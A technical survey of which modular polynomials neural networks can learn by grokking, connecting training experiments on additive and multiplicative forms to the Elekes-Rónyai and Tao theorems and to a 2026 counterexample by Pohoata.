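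With exactly cancelling phases, the two blocks need 289 + 288 = 577 squaring units and no softmax. Keeping the original terms instead takes three blocks and 865 units in total. One block computes xy, another computes x² + y², and the third adds the results.

The polynomial's factors modulo 97, x − 35y and x − 61y, could also serve as the new variables, which would make the polynomial a plain product. For x = 3 and y = 5, the factors are 22 and 86, and their product again leaves the remainder 49. This version saves no blocks, because it needs two for the factors and one for the product. It also works only for some primes. Modulo 23, the polynomial has no such factors because −3 is not a square, but completing the square still works and gives (x + 12y)² + 18y².

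### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The six tests involved no training. Their 100% accuracy confirms that the formula works and that a network of moderate size can compute these polynomials without storing each answer. It doesn't show that a network could learn such weights from examples. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* states that ordinary training fails on all six test cases, but the training runs it reports are on other polynomials. Extra layers alone don't seem to be enough either, since the transformer that failed on x³ + xy² + y in 2022 had two layers. Marchetti and colleagues also note that they construct the weights of their deeper networks without proving that training finds them.

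*Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes training the blocks separately, some on multiplication and one on addition, and then combining them, but it doesn't test this. The combination would very likely work, because two-layer networks learn both tasks, and if every block is correct on its whole table, a sharp enough softmax makes the combined network correct too. But someone has to know the polynomial to choose and connect the blocks, so such a test wouldn't show whether a network can learn the decomposition from the polynomial's values alone.

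Furuta and colleagues had already tried something similar in early 2024. They took a transformer trained on addition, subtraction or multiplication, froze either its input vectors or the rest of the network, and trained what remained on a new polynomial. This helped with simple expressions such as 2x + y, where frozen input vectors from addition reduced the required share of the table from 50% to 30%. For x² + xy + y², frozen input vectors from multiplication reduced it only from 80% to 70%, and those from addition raised it to 90%. With the rest of the network frozen, the transformer never learned this polynomial. No frozen part helped with x³ + xy or x³ + xy² + y. These results are only weak evidence against the proposal, because a single frozen part can't first multiply and then add.

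Training on several tasks at once worked better. When Furuta and colleagues trained one transformer on 30% of the tables for x² + y², (x + y)² and x² + xy + y² together, the first two tasks helped it generalise on the third. They suggest that all three tasks need the same internal representations. There may be a more specific reason, because

x² + xy + y² = ½·((x² + y²) + (x + y)²),

so a network that has learned the first two tasks already has two numbers whose sum, halved modulo 97, is the answer to the third.

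## 2024: a hypothesis about which polynomials training can learn

A network of moderate size can compute x³ + xy² + y with exact weights, but every attempt to train one on this polynomial alone had failed. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* builds on Gromov's remark about the additive form and proposes a rule for when training succeeds. The paper also appeared at a 2024 workshop as *On Learning Modular Polynomials*.

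### What the two hypotheses claim

The weak hypothesis is that a two-layer network trained on part of the table gets all the unseen pairs right if the task has the form h(g1(x) + g2(y)) modulo p and the training method, loss and regularisation are commonly used ones. The strong hypothesis extends this to any standard network without pre-training, including transformers and deeper networks.

As written, both hypotheses state only that the form is sufficient for learning, so they would still be true if networks learned every other polynomial too. But the surrounding discussion refers to a classification into learnable and non-learnable polynomials, and the appendix presents failures outside the form as evidence, so we need to test whether the form is necessary as well as sufficient.

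Taken literally, the first claim is too broad. A table with 1 in a single cell (a, b) and 0 everywhere else has the additive form. Let g1(a) and g2(b) be 1 and all other values of g1 and g2 be 0, and let h map 2 to 1 and everything else to 0. If the cell (a, b) is not among the training examples, a table of zeros would give the same examples, so no method could distinguish the two tables from them.

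The hypotheses also don't specify how much of the table is used for training. We can sensibly read the first claim as assuming enough data, but the second becomes harder to defend as we allow more data.

### Six tasks with the form and six without

For its main test, *Grokking Modular Polynomials* took three polynomials of the additive form and added one term to each, which destroys the form. It trained a network with 5,000 squaring units on each of the six polynomials, once modulo 97 and once modulo 23, using Adam, strong weight decay and half of the table. All twelve networks fitted their training examples perfectly. Their accuracy on the unseen pairs was:

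| Polynomial | Modulo 97 | Modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4x + y²)³ + xy | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 72.32% | 2.64% |

The successes include tasks that the paper's formula doesn't cover. The formula requires an invertible outer function, and (4x + y²)³ modulo 23 is the only one of the six tasks with the form that meets this requirement.

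Five of the six tasks without the form gave accuracies near chance, which is 1.03% modulo 97 and 4.3% modulo 23. On the unseen pairs, these five also had a mean squared error above 1/p, the error of a network that outputs zero everywhere.

The network had enough capacity to avoid its failures modulo 23. Two squaring units per cell are enough to store a whole table, or 1,058 units for 529 cells, and the network had 5,000. Weights that give the right answer everywhere therefore exist, but training didn't find them. Kam and colleagues, by contrast, studied restricted networks in which such weights often don't exist. When they loosened a bottleneck step by step, this kind of failure turned first into memorisation without generalisation, and then into grokking.

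### The task that reached 72%

The result for (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y modulo 97 follows almost exactly from how often cells repeat, so this polynomial probably isn't halfway between learnable and non-learnable, even though it looks that way. The paper doesn't comment on the result.

Modulo 97, the numbers x, 35x and 61x have the same cube. In this polynomial x appears only as x³, so these three rows of the table are identical. An unseen cell with x ≠ 0 therefore has two copies in the same column, and if half of the table is in the training set, the probability that it includes at least one copy is about 3/4. Allowing for the row x = 0, which has no copies, a network that can match identical rows but has learned nothing else gets about 74% of the unseen pairs right. The trained network got 72.32%. Modulo 23, no two numbers have the same cube, so no rows repeat, and accuracy drops to 2.64%, or 7 of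 265 unseen pairs.

Two of the other tasks have repeated cells as well, but these didn't help:

- (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² has the same value at (x, y) and (−x, −y). Copying would give about 50%, but the network got 3.93% modulo 97.
- (4x + y²)³ + xy has the same value modulo 97 at (x, y), (61x, 35y) and (35x, 61y). Copying would give about 75%, but the network got 2.27%.

Unlike identical rows, these copies change both inputs at once. The network can use the identical rows of (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y just by storing the same first-layer weights for x, 35x and 61x. It has no similar shortcut when the copy is in a different row and column.

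So the 72% doesn't make the boundary between polynomials that training can and can't learn much less clear, but it shows that test accuracy is an unreliable way to find that boundary. A better test would hold out all three copies together. The 72% also shows that the hypothesis can't be about formulas alone, because the same formula's table has different repetitions for different primes.

### Products need a form of their own

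*Grokking Modular Polynomials* includes multiplication among the tasks of the form h(g1(x) + g2(y)), although discrete logarithms add modulo p − 1, not p. The earlier proof that xy lacks this form relied on products with zero, but we can show by counting that xy still lacks it when zero is excluded.

Suppose that p is at least 5 and that xy = h(g1(x) + g2(y)) for all non-zero x and y, with the sum taken modulo p.

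1. If g1(x) = g1(x′), then xy = x′y, so x = x′. Hence g1 takes p − 1 different values and misses exactly one remainder, say u. In the same way, g2 misses exactly one remainder, v.
2. Without these gaps, each sum s would come from p pairs of values. The gaps remove the pair in which the first value is u and the pair in which the second is v. For s = u + v, these are the same pair, so p − 1 pairs remain. For every other s, only p − 2 remain.
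3. Each non-zero product comes from exactly p − 1 pairs (x, y), since y is determined once we choose x. Since h sees only the sum, these pairs must consist of all the pairs for one or more sums.
4. One sum with p − 2 pairs leaves a single pair missing, and no sum has so few pairs. Two sums already have too many. So each product needs a sum with exactly p − 1 pairs. There is only one such sum, but there are at least four products.

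For p = 5, four products need four pairs each, but only one of the five available sums has four pairs, and the others have three. The argument fails for p = 3, where the non-zero products do have the additive form.

The mistake is only in the wording of the hypothesis, not in the paper's weights for multiplication. The hypothesis has to include both the additive and the multiplicative form to cover the products that networks learn.

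The hypothesis distinguishes between polynomials only because it fixes the modulus of the sum. With ordinary whole-number addition, every table has the form h(g1(x) + g2(y)), because x + p·y is different for every pair and h can simply list the answers. A similar problem affects the approach of Park, Kim and Kim (2024) in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, which is based on a theorem that expresses any continuous function of several variables through one-variable functions and addition. They match the parts of this expression to the parts of a transformer and use what different operations have in common to transfer weights between tasks, which speeds up grokking. But the approach can't separate easy tasks from hard ones, because such an expression exists for every function.

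### Thirty-five tasks for a transformer

Furuta and colleagues provide a broader test, although they had a different classification in mind. They trained their one-layer transformer on 35 polynomials modulo 97. Of these, 31 have the additive or the multiplicative form. The other four are x² + xy + y², the same with an extra x, x³ + xy, and x³ + xy² + y. The number of polynomials that the transformer learned depends on the share of the table in the training set:

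| Polynomials | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one of the two forms | 22 of 31 | 30 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 |
| With neither form | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

With half of the table as training data, as in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, the two forms separate the tasks almost perfectly. The one exception is (x − y)⁴, on which the transformer averaged 91%. With less data, the form isn't sufficient for learning. It isn't necessary with more data, since the transformer learned x² + xy + y² at 80% of the table and also x³ + xy at 90%. The strong hypothesis is therefore false as a strict "only if", unless it includes a limit on the training share.

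The transformer didn't learn nine of the polynomials that have a form at 30%: 2x ± y, 2x ± 3y, xy ± y, x² − y, (x − y)³ and (x − y)⁴. It got 85% of the unseen pairs right on (x − y)⁴ and less than 10% on the other eight. Many of the nine need different codes for x and y, which is harder for a transformer that uses one set of vectors for both inputs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because x² + y needs different codes too, and the transformer learned it at 30%.

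Differences in how often each answer occurs don't explain why some polynomials are hard either. Furuta and colleagues compared these frequencies over 100 random splits into training and test data and found no clear difference between easy and hard polynomials. For example, x² + xy + y² is a product of two linear factors modulo 97, so the answer 0 occurs 193 times and every other answer 96 times, the same as for xy.

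### Mirror images in the table

The transformer's accuracy on x² + xy + y² rose from 34 to 74% as the share of the table used for training rose from 30 to 70%. Copies again account for nearly all of this accuracy, though it looks like partial learning. Swapping x and y doesn't change the answer, so training on a share r of the table includes the mirror images of about a share r of the unseen cells.

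The polynomial x² + xy + y² + x allows a check. Modulo 97,

x² + xy + y² + x = (x + 33)² + (x + 33)(y + 32) + (y + 32)² + 32,

so it has the same table as x² + xy + y², except that the rows, columns and answers have new names. The rows and columns shift by different amounts, so a swap of x and y no longer leaves the answer unchanged. If the transformer copies mirrored cells and does as well on the remaining ones as it does on this second polynomial, its accuracy on x² + xy + y² should be:

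| Training share | Accuracy with the extra x | Expected without it | Observed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.8% | 33% | 34% |
| 40% | 8.2% | 45% | 47% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% | 56% |
| 60% | 13% | 65% | 65% |
| 70% | 17% | 75% | 74% |

The agreement is close at all five shares. Apart from the swap, the transformer learned about equally little of the two polynomials.

The swap also helps explain why the transformer learned x² + xy + y² when trained on 80% of the pairs. If it treats (x, y) and (y, x) as the same question, its training data covers about 96% of the questions. Adding the extra x breaks this symmetry, and the transformer got only 42% of the unseen pairs right when trained on 80% of the pairs, and 67% when trained on 90%.

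This is a problem for the strong hypothesis because renaming the inputs and outputs never changes whether a task has one of the two forms, but it can determine whether a transformer with shared input vectors learns the task. The form alone therefore can't predict how much data such a transformer needs. Renaming makes no difference to a network with separate weights for x and y.

At a training share of 90%, Furuta and colleagues' transformer learned x³ + xy modulo 97 but failed modulo 59 and modulo 113. They were surprised that the smaller modulus was not easier, but the failure modulo 113 is stranger, because Gromov had found that less data is needed as the modulus grows. Of the three primes, only 97 has three cube roots of 1, so modulo 97 x³ + xy has the same value at (x, y), (35x, 61y) and (61x, 35y). At a share of 90%, about 99% of the unseen cells have at least one of these matching cells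 in the training set. This could be why the transformer succeeded modulo 97, but nobody has tested it. At 80%, about 96% of the unseen cells have a match, and the transformer still got only 16% right.

### Fourier patterns in easy and hard polynomials

Furuta and colleagues looked for a difference inside the networks by applying the Fourier transform to the weights and computing two measures. The first counts the frequencies that are at least half as strong as the strongest one, so it is low if a few frequencies dominate. The second compares the cosine and sine components at each frequency and is low if one outweighs the other.

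For powers of x + y, a few frequencies dominated the input vectors, as for addition. For x² + y², the input vectors contained many frequencies, mostly as cosines, but the output vectors had only a few strong ones. Furuta and colleagues describe this as a mixture of the patterns for multiplication and addition. The weights for sums of one-variable functions would give the same pattern without any multiplication. Their first layer stores cosines of x², which are the same at x and −x and therefore contain no sines when the inputs are in their natural order. Completing the square in kx² − jx shows that such a wave contains every frequency j equally strongly, provided the network uses its cosine and sine equally. The output weights are cosines of the answer itself, so they contain only a few frequencies. The symmetry of x² also fits the finding that the preference for cosines is stronger for even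 exponents, because an odd power changes sign with x.

For x² + xy + y², the input vectors had no dominant frequencies, and the first measure didn't change during training. These results don't show that the polynomial lacks Fourier structure for a network to find. Furuta and colleagues trained on 30% of the table unless they say otherwise, and at that share the transformer had learned little beyond the swap. If they used 30% here, they compared networks that generalised with one that mostly memorised. The spectrum of the transformer that learned this polynomial, at 80%, would be more informative.

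Training can succeed without sparse input vectors. Furuta and colleagues froze the input vectors at random values, and the transformer still learned addition, subtraction and multiplication. This is possible because each vector has 128 entries and there are only 97 numbers, so the next layer can turn the vectors into any lookup table.

### Training on related tasks together

The failures outside the two forms also depend on training one task at a time. Joint training with x² + y² and (x + y)² helped the transformer learn x² + xy + y², and Furuta and colleagues found a similar benefit for xy + y from training it together with x + y.

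Mixtures with (x + y)³ helped less. Accuracy on x³ + xy and on x³ + xy² + y improved but levelled off below 100%. Here the easy task doesn't provide what the network needs for the other two, because the value of (x + y)³ doesn't determine the value of either. For example, x + y is 0 at both (0, 0) and (2, −2), but x³ + xy is 0 at the first point and 4 at the second.

Sharing a network can also hinder learning. When Furuta and colleagues trained addition, subtraction and multiplication together, 30% of each table was not enough, though it is enough when each operation is trained separately. Accuracy on multiplication rose most slowly, and they suspect that the different Fourier patterns conflict.

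### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) later reported on a two-layer transformer trained on six operations modulo 97, using 50% of the input pairs. The transformer learned x + y, x − y, xy and x² + y² within about 1,900 to 3,400 steps. On x² + xy + y² and x³ + xy, it never got more than 78% of the unseen pairs right. These results agree with the boundary between the forms, but Furuta and colleagues had already listed both hard polynomials, so the results don't extend the test to new ones.

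A network can generalise on a task that combines sums and products. *NeuralGrok* (2025), which introduces a method for speeding up grokking by transforming the gradients, reports that a four-layer transformer generalised on ac + bd − e modulo 7. The hypotheses do not apply to this task, because it has five inputs and they cover only two.

It also requires much less of the network. There are only 49 pairs (a, c), and each occurs in 343 of the 16,807 rows, so the transformer could memorise the 49 products and then learn to add them. In a table with two inputs, each pair occurs only once, and memorising its answer doesn't help with any other pair.

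*Grokking Modular Polynomials* does not prove its hypotheses. According to the paper, a proof would need both a robust classification of the polynomials and an understanding of which solutions training tends to find.

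## 2000 to 2026: how to tell whether a polynomial has the required form

The cosine weights for a single hidden layer cover polynomials of the additive and multiplicative forms, and the 2024 hypothesis predicts that training succeeds on the same polynomials. But a polynomial's formula doesn't always show whether it has one of these forms. Trying every combination of univariate parts and outer function is impossible, because modulo 97 there are 97^291 combinations for each form.

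### How rare the two forms are

Together, the two forms account for at most 2·p^(3p) of the p^(p²) tables. For p = 97, the probability that a table picked at random has either form is therefore below 10^(−18,115).

This bound is useless for very small primes. Modulo 3, it allows 39,366 tables, but only 19,683 exist. Modulo 5, however, it allows fewer than one table in four million.

However, we can infer little from the count about the polynomials that researchers train networks on. Low-degree polynomials are also a tiny fraction of all tables, so the two forms could be common or rare among them. To find out, we need a test that starts from the formula.

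### The derivative test

Treat x and y as real numbers for now. Let f_x be the derivative of f with respect to x while y stays fixed, and f_y the derivative with respect to y while x stays fixed. If f = h(g1(x) + g2(y)), the chain rule gives

f_x = h′(g1(x) + g2(y)) · g1′(x),

f_y = h′(g1(x) + g2(y)) · g2′(y).

Both contain the same factor h′, which cancels in the ratio:

f_x/f_y = g1′(x)/g2′(y).

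The logarithm of this ratio is a function of x minus a function of y. Differentiating with respect to x removes the function of y, and differentiating the rest with respect to y gives zero. So every polynomial of the additive form satisfies

∂²/∂x∂y log|f_x/f_y| = 0.

For the multiplicative form, the ratio is g1′(x)/g1(x) divided by g2′(y)/g2(y). This is also a function of x divided by a function of y, so the mixed derivative is zero again. The test therefore covers both forms but doesn't distinguish between them.

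The converse also holds. If the mixed derivative is zero, we can write f_x/f_y = u(x)/v(y). Let U and V be antiderivatives of u and v, and use s = U(x) + V(y) and t = U(x) − V(y) as new coordinates. The chain rule gives f_x = u·(f_s + f_t) and f_y = v·(f_s − f_t). Since f_x/u equals f_y/v, f_t must be zero, so f depends only on s. De Zeeuw (2016) sketches this proof in *A survey of Elekes-Rónyai-type problems* and traces the test to a paper by György Elekes and Lajos Rónyai, who credited the converse to Jarai.

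Here is the test for four polynomials from the training experiments:

| Polynomial | f_x | f_y | Mixed derivative of log(f_x/f_y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 12(4x + y²)² | 6y(4x + y²)² | 0 |
| xy + x + y | y + 1 | x + 1 | 0 |
| x² + xy + y² | 2x + y | x + 2y | 6(x² − y²)/((2x + y)²(x + 2y)²) |
| x³ + xy² + y | 3x² + y² | 2xy + 1 | −12xy/(3x² + y²)² − 2/(2xy + 1)² |

In the first row, the ratio is 2/y, which doesn't contain x. In the second, it is (y + 1)/(x + 1), whose logarithm is log(y + 1) − log(x + 1). The other two polynomials fail because the mixed derivative isn't zero everywhere. At x = 1 and y = 0, it is 3/2 for x² + xy + y² and −2 for x³ + xy² + y.

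Completing the square doesn't make x² + xy + y² pass the test, because one of the two squares still contains both variables. The three polynomials that *Grokking Modular Polynomials* made by adding a term to a polynomial of the additive form also fail.

### Where the test stops working modulo p

To use the test modulo p, we can multiply out the denominators. With a further subscript for each further derivative, the condition becomes

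f_y²·(f_x·f_xxy − f_xx·f_xy) = f_x²·(f_y·f_xyy − f_yy·f_xy).

Both sides are polynomials whose coefficients we can reduce modulo p. The chain rule still holds if we define the derivative of x^n as n·x^(n−1). Therefore, a polynomial that fails this identity modulo p can't equal h(g1(x) + g2(y)) or h(g1(x)·g2(y)) term by term for any polynomials g1, g2 and h.

Whether a polynomial has the additive form can depend on the prime. The mixed derivative for x² + xy + y² contains the factor 6, which is zero modulo 3. Modulo 3, the coefficient 1 is the same as −2, so x² + xy + y² equals (x − y)², which has the additive form.

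A more serious limit comes from Fermat's little theorem, by which x^p and x have the same values modulo p. Two different polynomials can therefore have the same table. Take x² + 2x³y + y² modulo 5. It fails the test, since the mixed derivative is 6 at x = 1 and y = 0, which leaves 1 modulo 5. But x⁶ equals x² for every remainder modulo 5, so the table is the same as that of

(x³ + y)² = x⁶ + 2x³y + y².

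The table has the additive form even though the polynomial fails the test. The same thing happens modulo 97 with the univariate part x⁴⁹, since x⁹⁸ has the same values as x². A failed test therefore does not rule out that some univariate parts of high degree produce the table.

Passing the test does not quite guarantee the required form modulo p either. Going from the test back to the form requires integration, and no polynomial has the derivative x^(p−1) modulo p, because the derivative of x^p is p·x^(p−1), which is zero.

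### Comparing rows and columns

For a given prime, we can often rule out both forms by looking at the table itself. Suppose that no two columns are identical. Then g2 must have a different value for each y, because two inputs with the same value of g2 would have the same column. There are p inputs and p possible values, so g2 takes every remainder exactly once. This has a consequence for each form:

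- In the additive form, each row lists the values of h at all p remainders, in some order. Every row therefore contains the same answers equally often.
- In the multiplicative form, g2(y) is zero for one y, and the whole column for this y consists of the answer h(0).

The table of x² + xy + y² modulo 97 has neither property. No two columns are identical, because the difference between the columns for y and y′ is x(y − y′) + y² − y′², which is zero for all x only if y = y′. The value 0 occurs once in row 0, at y = 0, but twice in row 1, at y = 35 and y = 61, which rules out the additive form. No column is constant, since a quadratic polynomial in x takes each value at most twice. This rules out the multiplicative form as well, so no univariate parts of any degree can produce this table.

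The polynomials x³ + xy² + y and x³ + xy have neither form modulo 97. For x³ + xy² + y, row 0 is y, so all columns differ and row 0 contains each answer once. Row 1 is y² + y + 1, which repeats answers, so the additive form is impossible. The columns of x³ + xy also all differ, but row 0 contains only zeros while row 1 contains each answer once, which again rules out the additive form. The multiplicative form is impossible for both polynomials because neither table has a constant column. The failures in the training experiments on these polynomials therefore concern tables without either form, not tables whose form is hard to see.

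These comparisons can only rule a form out. For example, there are 161,280 tables modulo 5 in which every row and column contains each answer exactly once. All of them have the property required for the additive form, but only 17,280 have the form.

For polynomials of degree 2, comparing rows and columns agrees with the derivative test modulo every odd prime, which gives a complete answer. A polynomial with no mixed term is a sum of univariate parts. If there is a mixed term b·xy, the polynomial has the multiplicative form exactly when it has no x² or y² term, and the additive form exactly when it is a quadratic function of a single combination ux + vy.

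Modulo 97, this leaves 193 out of every 912,673 quadratic polynomials with a mixed term, or about one in 4,700. The forms are also rare among simple polynomials that mix the variables. For example, x² + b·xy + y² has one of the forms for only three of the 97 values of b, which are 0, 2 and −2.

### Elekes and Rónyai: counting values over the real numbers

Mathematicians found the same two forms while studying how many different values a polynomial takes, long before anyone trained networks on modular polynomials.

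The question goes back to Erdős and Szemerédi, who proved in 1983 that a large finite set of whole numbers can't have both few sums and few products. The numbers from 1 to n have only 2n − 1 different sums but many products, while the first n powers of 2 have only 2n − 1 different products but many sums. Elekes suggested that most polynomials should take many values on every large grid, since they combine addition and multiplication. A grid here means all pairs (a, b) with a from a set A and b from a set B, where A and B each contain n numbers.

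When x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 10, for example, (x + y)² takes 19 different values and x² + xy + y² takes 54. A polynomial that is symmetric in x and y can take at most 55. Modulo 97, the counts are 19 and 50.

Polynomials of the two forms are exceptions. For h(g1(x) + g2(y)), we can choose A and B so that the values of g1 on A and g2 on B are evenly spaced, with the same spacing. There are then at most 2n − 1 different sums, and h can't increase this number. For the multiplicative form, we choose values that grow by a constant factor.

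Elekes and Rónyai proved in 2000 that there are no other exceptions. *Polynomials vanishing on grids* (Raz, Sharir and Solymosi, 2014) restates the theorem as follows. For a fixed degree and constant c, if a real polynomial f of that degree takes at most c·n values on some n-by-n grid, and n is above a threshold that depends on c, then f has the additive or the multiplicative form, and its univariate parts and outer function are polynomials.

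The theorem allows any real numbers in A and B, which matters for polynomials such as x² + y². When A and B both consist of the square roots of the integers from 1 to n, this polynomial takes at most 2n values. Solymosi (2012) points out in *Expanding Polynomials over the Rationals* that it behaves differently on rational numbers. Chang had proved that no choice of rational sets keeps its number of values proportional to n. A network with one-hot inputs resembles the real case because it can also adapt to each univariate part.

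### Why these two forms appear

Raz and colleagues also showed that every other polynomial takes at least c·n^(4/3) values, where the constant c depends on the degree. De Zeeuw outlines the argument, which shows where the two forms come from.

1. Count the coincidences, meaning all (a, b, a′, b′) with f(a, b) = f(a′, b′). If f takes only V values on the n² pairs, there are at least n⁴/V coincidences.
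2. For each pair (a, a′), the points (y, y′) with f(a, y) = f(a′, y′) form a curve. A coincidence is a point (b, b′) that lies on this curve.
3. There are n² such points and n² curves. If only a limited number of curves pass through any two points, points and curves meet at most about n^(8/3) times. Together with the first step, this gives V of at least about n^(4/3).

The third step fails if many pairs (a, a′) give the same curve. For f = x + y, the curve is y − y′ = a′ − a, which depends only on a′ − a. With n evenly spaced numbers, the n² pairs give only 2n − 1 different curves. The hard part of the proof is showing that curves coincide this often only for the two forms.

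If f may be a fraction of two polynomials, a third form appears over the real numbers:

h((g1(x) + g2(y))/(1 − g1(x)·g2(y))).

This is the formula for the tangent of a sum of two angles. Huicochea (2019), in *Elekes-Rónyai Theorem Revisited*, extended the bound n^(4/3) to fractions, with these three forms as exceptions. Over the complex numbers, only the first two are needed, because a change of variables that uses i, the square root of −1, turns the third form into the multiplicative one. The same change works modulo 97, where 22² is −1, but not modulo 23, where −1 has no square root.

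Elekes and Szabó later extended the theorem to equations F(x, y, z) = 0, where z need not be a polynomial in x and y. The exceptions then also include the addition of points on elliptic curves. Exceptions are also harder to recognise in this setting, because the derivative test first requires solving for one variable. *A Geometric Criterion for Degeneracy in the Elekes-Szabó Theorem* (2026) addresses this problem.

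### Tao's theorem for finite fields

Tao's *Expanding polynomials over finite fields of large characteristic*, published in 2015, contains a version for finite fields. For the remainders modulo a prime p, it reads as follows. For every degree d there is a constant C such that, if p is at least C, every polynomial f of degree at most d satisfies at least one of three conditions:

- f = h(g1(x) + g2(y)) for some polynomials h, g1 and g2, as an identity between polynomials;
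- f = h(g1(x)·g2(y)) for some polynomials h, g1 and g2, in the same sense;
- f takes at least p/C values on every grid A × B for which the sizes of A and B have a product of at least C·p^(2 − 1/8).

In the first two cases, the polynomials h, g1 and g2 can be chosen with degree at most d. Tao doesn't consider the exponent 1/8 optimal. It comes from the number of times his proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

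If p is large enough, the theorem also shows that a low-degree polynomial f must satisfy the first or second condition whenever its table has the additive form, even if the univariate parts g1 and g2 are arbitrary functions. A run of L consecutive remainders contains g1(x) for L inputs x on average, so some run contains it for at least L inputs. Let A be the set of these inputs, and choose B for g2 in the same way. On the grid A × B, f takes at most 2L − 1 values. If L is slightly above √C·p^(15/16), the grid is large enough that the third condition would require at least p/C values. For large p, p/C is more than 2L − 1, so the third condition fails. The same argument works for the multiplicative form, with successive powers of a primitive root instead of consecutive remainders.

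This doesn't help for the primes in the training experiments. The theorem states only that C exists, and even if C were 1, the argument would work only for p above 65,536. We still have to compare rows and columns when p = 97.

Tao's theorem classifies polynomials by the same two forms that matter for the learning hypotheses, though *Grokking Modular Polynomials* doesn't cite it in discussing those hypotheses. The match is only an observation, since neither Tao nor Elekes and Rónyai deals with training, and no theorem here connects the number of values a polynomial takes on a grid to the weights that gradient descent finds.

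The number of values a polynomial takes on such grids is only loosely connected to how much data the transformer of Furuta and colleagues needs. The transformer uses one set of vectors for both inputs, which one might compare to another theorem of Tao's, where A and B must be the same set. Fewer polynomials are exceptions in that theorem. In the additive case, g1 and g2 must be multiples of the same polynomial, apart from constants, so 2x + y is still an exception but x² + y is not. If the number of values determined how much data the transformer needs, one would expect it to need less for 2x + y, but it needed 50% of the table for 2x + y and only 30% for x² + y.

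### June 2026: a counterexample to the conjectured growth rate

Elekes had conjectured much more than the theorem of 2000 proved. He expected the number of values that a polynomial with neither form takes on an n-by-n grid to grow faster than n^(2 − ε) for every positive ε. The example x² + xy + y² supported this, since it takes n²/√(log n) values, up to a constant factor, when x and y range from 1 to n.

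Pohoata (2026), in *Split Primes and the Elekes-Rónyai Problem*, disproves the conjecture with the polynomial

x + y + (x − y)².

He shows that, for some fixed c > 0, there are arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers on which it takes at most |A|^(2 − c) values.

He shows that this polynomial has neither form by comparing its terms. In the additive form, the mixed term would require a quadratic outer function and linear univariate parts, so the polynomial would be a quadratic function of one combination ux + vy. Its quadratic part (x − y)² forces this combination to be a multiple of x − y. The linear part would then also be a multiple of x − y, but it is x + y. In the multiplicative form, a polynomial of degree 2 that depends on both variables can have only xy as its quadratic part, not (x − y)². The derivative test gives the same result, with a mixed derivative of −32t/(1 − 4t²)²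 for t = x − y.

The construction starts from a related polynomial, Q(x + y) + (x − y)², where Q is a product of different odd primes. Modulo each of these primes, the first term is 0, so the value is a square. Only (q + 1)/2 of the q remainders modulo an odd prime q are squares, including 0. For Q = 3 · 5 · 7, the values can therefore have only 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 of the 105 remainders modulo Q, or about 23%.

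With whole numbers and a fixed Q, this saves only a constant factor. Pohoata therefore uses extensions of the whole numbers whose degree d grows. In these number systems, each prime factor of Q splits into d separate prime ideals, and the value must be a square modulo each of them. The 23% in the example would become 0.23^d. The size of A also grows exponentially with d, so the saving is a fixed power of n, provided Q has enough prime factors to outweigh some losses in the counting. Replacing x and y by Qx and Qy turns the polynomial into Q² times x + y + (x − y)², so dividing all numbers in A by Q gives the result for the fixed polynomial. Pohoata took parts of this method from two constructions from the previous month, one of which was OpenAI's counterexample to an Erdős conjecture about unit distances.

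The theorem of 2000 still holds. For every real polynomial with neither form, including Pohoata's x + y + (x − y)², the number of values on an n × n grid grows faster than n. Solymosi and Zahl's lower bound of a constant times n^(3/2) values is still the best general one. The smallest possible number of values for Pohoata's polynomial therefore grows with an exponent between 3/2 and 2 − c. Tao's theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture either.

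Modulo 97, the new polynomial also has neither form. No two of its columns are identical and none is constant. The only answer that occurs exactly once is 24 in row 0 and 26 in row 1. The polynomial differs from the easy polynomial (x − y)² only by the linear term x + y, so it is a natural test case for the learning hypothesis. Neither Furuta and colleagues nor *Grokking Modular Polynomials* trained a network on it.

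## 2026: recoding the inputs and outputs of a task

A small change to a formula can remove its additive form, but a task can also keep that form while its polynomial becomes unrecognizable. Two studies from 2026 distinguish a task from its notation. In July, Kam and colleagues changed how numbers enter a network. In October, Gu, Zhao and colleagues renamed the inputs and outputs of x + y modulo 97 in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*.

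### A network with only k + 1 waves

The network of Kam and colleagues receives each number as a fixed point on the unit circle, which we can write as ω^x, with ω at the angle 2π/p. With complex weights u_j, w_j and v_j for hidden unit j, its output is

output(x, y) = Σ_j v_j · (u_j·ω^x + w_j·ω^y)^k.

The target is ω^f(x, y), the point for the right answer f(x, y).

By the binomial theorem, each hidden unit contributes only products of the form ω^(lx)·ω^((k−l)y), with l from 0 to k. The whole output is therefore

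c_0·ω^(ky) + c_1·ω^(x + (k−1)y) + … + c_k·ω^(kx).

The weights control only the k + 1 coefficients. With k + 1 hidden units, the coefficients can already take any values, so further units add nothing.

To see whether a task fits, we can split its target into the p² waves ω^(ux + vy), where u and v range from 0 to p − 1. The strength of a wave is the absolute value of the average of ω^(f(x, y) − ux − vy) over all pairs (x, y), and the squares of all strengths add up to 1. The network can compute the task only if every wave with non-zero strength is one of the network's k + 1 waves.

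A task mx + ny is a single wave. For small non-negative m and n, the network can compute it if and only if m + n = k. With k = 3, for example, it can compute 2x + y but not x + y.

The product xy contains every wave. Its exponent is

xy − ux − vy = (x − v)(y − u) − uv.

The last part only rotates the average. In the first part, summing over y gives 0 for every x except x = v, where it gives p. So the average has size p/p² = 1/p for every u and v.

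For x² + y², the two variables separate, and completing the square in x² − ux leaves the Gauss sum G = Σ ω^(x²), apart from a rotation. To find its size, we can write

|G|² = Σ ω^(x² − z²) = Σ ω^((x − z)(x + z)),

summed over all x and z. This is the same kind of sum as for xy and equals p, so |G| = √p. Each variable contributes an average of size √p/p, and together they again give 1/p for every wave.

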